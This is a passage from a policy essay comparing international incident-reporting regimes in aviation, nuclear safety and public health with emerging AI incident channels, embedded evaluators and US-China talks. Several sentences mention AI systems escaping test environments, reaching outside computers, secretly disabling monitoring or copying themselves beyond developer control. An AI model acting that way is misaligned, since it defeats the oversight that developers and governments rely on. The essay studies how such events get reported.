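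That crash was also the system's best-known recent failure, because it was the second of its kind. Another 737 MAX, flown by Indonesia's Lion Air, had crashed five months earlier with 189 people on board. The Lion Air plane had developed the same fault the day before its crash, and a different crew had landed it safely. According to Indonesia's investigators, that crew's written report left out the most alarming symptoms, and the plane flew again. Boeing had known since 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAXs, but it told the American regulator only after the Lion Air crash.

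A crew from a country with high power distance and an aircraft manufacturer from a country with low power distance both withheld some of what they knew. In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the regulator and gave their employees the whistleblower protection that airline staff already had.

ICAO also audits how well countries supervise their airlines. The audits were voluntary when they began in the 1990s, and ICAO made them compulsory in 1999. But it cannot force a government to publish anything. In March 2022 a China Eastern plane crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under ICAO's rules, countries should publish a final report within a year if possible, but three years after the crash China had not published one.

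### Radiation that crosses borders

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl accident. If an accident could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material into another country, the government responsible must notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must say when and where the accident happened and what kind it was. Governments negotiated the convention quickly, partly because it requires so little of them. The government responsible decides whether the release is significant, and there is no penalty for failing to notify.

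In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a common scale for nuclear events, on which level 1 is an anomaly and level 7 a major accident. Countries rate their own events. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7. Later that year the IAEA's members made the agency responsible for publishing its own analysis during an emergency, so that the world would no longer depend entirely on the affected government's account.

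Plant operators exchange reports of events more privately through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989. Members also inspect one another's plants. The detailed findings stay confidential, so inspectors can be blunt without publicly embarrassing the operator. After Fukushima, the association began inspecting plants every four years instead of about every six, and examining preparations for severe accidents more closely.

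Radiation detectors can reveal an unreported leak without revealing its cause. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, although no country had reported an accident. Scientists used the measurements and wind patterns to trace the leak to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. Other countries learned roughly where and when the leak had happened, but operators of similar plants never learned what had gone wrong.

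### Outbreaks that governments would rather hide

Until 2007, international health rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In November 2002, people in Guangdong, China, began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS, which eventually killed 774 people. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, after rumours had spread online. Officials in Beijing continued to understate the number of cases until April, when a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, gave journalists much higher figures.

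Under the revised International Health Regulations, which governments adopted in 2005, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

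Two positive answers are enough to require a report. For four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is always reportable.

The WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or doctors' messages. It must ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

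The WHO used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a public notice from Wuhan about unexplained pneumonia. The next day they asked China to verify it, and China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the illness. The WHO learned of the outbreak without a formal notification, but it still depended on China to find out how easily the disease spread.

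An independent panel later recommended that WHO experts should be able to enter a country at short notice. Governments did not agree to this, and their 2024 amendments instead added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries apply the rules. The United States rejected the amendments, citing national sovereignty, so countries with open governments can also be reluctant to accept outside scrutiny.

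Prompt reporting can also harm a country. South Africa reported the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations offered no compensation. Officials elsewhere could reasonably conclude that it is better to let another country report a new variant first.

### How each design copes with unequal willingness

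| Design choice | Example | What it does for reluctant members | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nuclear operators' inspections | Protects reputation, which matters most where a public admission is humiliating | The public can't check whether anyone fixed the problem |
| Leniency | Denmark's law for air traffic controllers | Reduces the penalty for admitting an error | People must trust the officials who promise it |
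| Common definitions | The WHO's four questions | Leaves less room to call an incident something else | Each country still applies them to its own events |
| Detection without confession | Radiation monitors | Finds events that nobody reports | Seldom reveals the cause |
| Peer review | ICAO's audits | Can find weaknesses before an accident | Reviewers need permission to enter, and may go easy on colleagues |

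Confidentiality makes it easier to admit an error for engineers who mainly fear humiliation, and leniency does the same for those who mainly fear dismissal. A reporting system that covers many countries probably needs both. Confidentiality alone would do little in a country where the body that receives the reports also punishes mistakes.

Independent detection is the only one of the five that still works when a country reports nothing. Suppose country A reports 50% of the incidents it knows about and country B reports 10%. Outside monitors then find 40% of each country's incidents, whether or not anyone has reported them. The share that becomes known is

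**1 − (1 − reporting rate) × (1 − share found by outsiders)**

For country A this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%, and for country B it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. The fivefold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.5, even though people in country B are no more honest than before. The gap would shrink less if country B were also better at hiding incidents from the monitors.

Monitors can also give managers more reason to report a fault before outsiders find it. But outsiders usually can't detect AI faults from a distance, as they could the radiation that drifted over Sweden. When a model misbehaves in a test, the evidence usually stays in its developer's logs unless the model reaches someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

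### Forms, questionnaires and a members' club

International work on AI reporting has advanced furthest on a common definition of what a report should contain. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) lists 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. They include what happened, what kind of AI was involved, and who was harmed and how badly. Governments can choose whether to use the framework and can adapt it to their own laws. They also decide when a company has to report.

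In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish their answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. The questions are about how a company deals with incidents, so a company can answer all of them truthfully without mentioning any errors.

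The Japanese response is still interesting because the cultural theory predicts few voluntary reports from Japan. Japan's government launched the process, and Japanese companies may have treated an official invitation almost as an instruction. Companies also risk much less loss of face by describing a procedure than by admitting that it failed.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange warnings is the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear operators' association. Members can tell one another about a vulnerability without telling the public. But they have not agreed to inspect one another's laboratories, so nobody outside a company checks whether it is withholding warnings. The Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) are all American. A warning shared among members may never reach DeepSeek or Mistral, even if the fault is in software they also use.

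### Shanghai's new organisation and the 24-country assessment

China has been building a separate institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as promoting international cooperation and making sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Twelve founders are in Asia, ten are in Africa, and the others include Russia, Serbia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

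The new organisation's stated aims do not include a duty to report incidents. It could move towards one, since a separate statement from a high-level meeting in Shanghai that week called for early warnings of risk, emergency response and international crisis management, according to the World Internet Conference. However, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not join. A reporting system that covers China and many countries without frontier developers would have few foreign incidents to share with its members.

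The World Internet Conference's assessment shows that most governments could contribute little to any such system. It checked 24 countries for public evidence, up to 31 August 2026, of 22 kinds of arrangement. The shares of countries with "relatively stable" arrangements included the following:

| Arrangement | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring AI risks | About two-thirds |
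| Taking part in international bodies and shared testing standards | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | About 40% |
| Cross-border notices, shared cases and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

Governments evidently meet about AI much more readily than they tell each other what has gone wrong with it. About six of 24 countries had an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to use it and a public record of having dealt with at least one incident since 2024. The channel did not have to cover near misses, so even these countries may receive no reports of them.

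The assessment probably understates how much some governments are told. It counted only rules that explicitly mention AI, so it excluded China's general duty to report cybersecurity incidents within hours. The researchers also warn that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it. A government that receives reports but publishes nothing about them would score badly, much as a secretive company does in audits of published policies.

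High-income countries were generally better prepared, as one would expect if the main obstacles were money and expertise. National culture does not obviously explain the results. Researchers could compare each country's results with its power distance score, but they would have to control for income, because rich countries also tend to score lower.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

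The United States and China, the two countries with the most capable models, agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

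The American and Chinese governments use different names for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and announced a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, refers to "AI incidents" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but the governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which will be much harder.

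A near miss earlier in the year shows why they might want such a channel. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026) retells a CNN report that American military analysts had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

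Wang suspects that this episode led to the agreement, because negotiators met two days after CNN published the story. Neither government has confirmed a link. If the story is accurate, it is an example of an incident that neither country would want to report. The Americans would have had to admit that they nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

Before the next round of talks, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out what China might want from them. The commentary came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It called for a shared scale of risks and for rules on which events to report, how quickly and in how much detail. It also called for consequences if a side fails to report. These demands are sensible, and stricter than anything in the convention that followed Chernobyl. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a Californian state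 senator, who suggested that California could start cooperating with China before Washington was ready.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

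President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions. Thorbecke quotes the single line about AI in China's official summary, which called for better communication and for keeping the technology "always under human control". Neither account included any rules for the incident channel. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

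A direct line between governments is useful only if both are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way during a crisis, when both governments would need it most.

The two governments also have not offered each other any leniency. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who reported that a model had escaped its developer's control would give the United States an argument for even tighter restrictions. South Africa was similarly punished for reporting omicron, though not by its rivals. If China reports few incidents through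 the channel, the risk of tighter restrictions would be enough to explain it, without any appeal to face or deference.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This may be easier to agree on than incident reports, because promising to test a model does not require anyone to admit that something has already gone wrong.

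### Evaluators inside the companies

Some American developers have begun to let outsiders work inside the company, where they can find problems it has not reported. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

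OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator's access to logs is the closest thing in AI to a radiation monitor, which can detect an accident that nobody has admitted. The evaluator does not have to rely on an engineer to admit a mistake or a manager to report it to superiors. Unlike a radiation monitor, she may also be able to find out why it happened.

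An evaluator with access to logs may still find nothing. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs to find its three incidents of 2026. If each had left traces in only one run, an evaluator who read 10,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 20% chance of finding at least one. She would need good software for searching the logs, or a tip from someone who knew where to look.

The tips an embedded evaluator gets depend on whether staff feel free to talk to her. Whichever side is right in OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over his communication with METR, OpenAI's employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An embedded evaluator therefore reduces the effect of a company's culture on what outsiders learn, but doesn't remove it.

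The comparison with banks also makes the new arrangements look stronger than they are. Bank examiners act under a law that the bank can't change, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could end the arrangement. Even legal powers are not always enough. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had identified many weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

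No Chinese or European developer is publicly known to have given an outside evaluator similar access. According to Thorbecke, Tencent and DeepSeek have used outside evaluators, but to test particular models, not to work inside the company. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they probably wouldn't reveal past incidents, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a manager ignoring a warning about it. China's government could place its own inspectors inside companies more easily than a foreign nonprofit could, though their findings might never become public.

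Europe relies on legal powers instead. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. A panel of scientists can alert the office to suspected risks, much as unofficial reports can alert the WHO. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in the EU as well as to European developers such as Mistral. But an official who visits after an alert will miss things that someone working on site every day might notice.

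### One standard or many channels

A single global standard would make the same event reportable everywhere. A developer that sells its models in 50 countries could file one report, and could not avoid scrutiny by moving its tests to a country with weaker rules. Counts of reported events from different countries would also be easier to compare. At present, a company may have to report that a model secretly disabled its monitoring in California but not in China, so counts could differ even if staff in both places are equally honest.

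The main argument against a single standard is that people in different countries respond differently to the same rule. American crew training was less effective when airlines outside the United States used it unchanged. Japanese companies may treat voluntary guidance as an order, while American ones may ignore whatever the law does not require. Staff in one country may trust a ministry's promise of confidentiality, while staff in another may trust only a university or a professional association. A national reporting channel can take account of these differences.

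A detailed AI treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it. Governments took ten years to agree on the current international health regulations after deciding to revise them in 1995, and frontier AI developers replace their models every few months. The World Internet Conference therefore recommends that countries keep their own reporting systems and connect them through common fields, such as a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. It also suggests named contact points in each country, response deadlines and joint exercises.

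Common fields standardise only the reports that exist. If Chinese law does not require a company to report a deceptive model, there will be no Chinese report to convert into the common format. As a compromise, countries could agree on a very short list of AI events that must always be reported, as smallpox cases must be under the health regulations, and leave the rest to national rules. The list might include the theft of a frontier model's weights and a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control.

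This combination seems better than a full global standard or purely national systems. A short list would be quicker to negotiate, and national channels could experiment with ways to make people less afraid of reporting. But the combination would still depend on governments being willing to pass on bad news about their own companies, so it needs a source of information that governments don't control.

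The common format should also record who first noticed each incident, so that researchers can estimate reporting rates. If outside evaluators find 50 incidents at developers in one country, and the companies had already reported 25 of them, the reporting rate is about 50%. If companies in another country had reported only 5 of 50, the rate is about 10%. These estimates would be too high if companies are more likely to report the incidents that evaluators can find. Researchers could still use them to compare willingness to report much more directly than they could with counts of published incidents, and without surveys that ask people to describe their own honesty.
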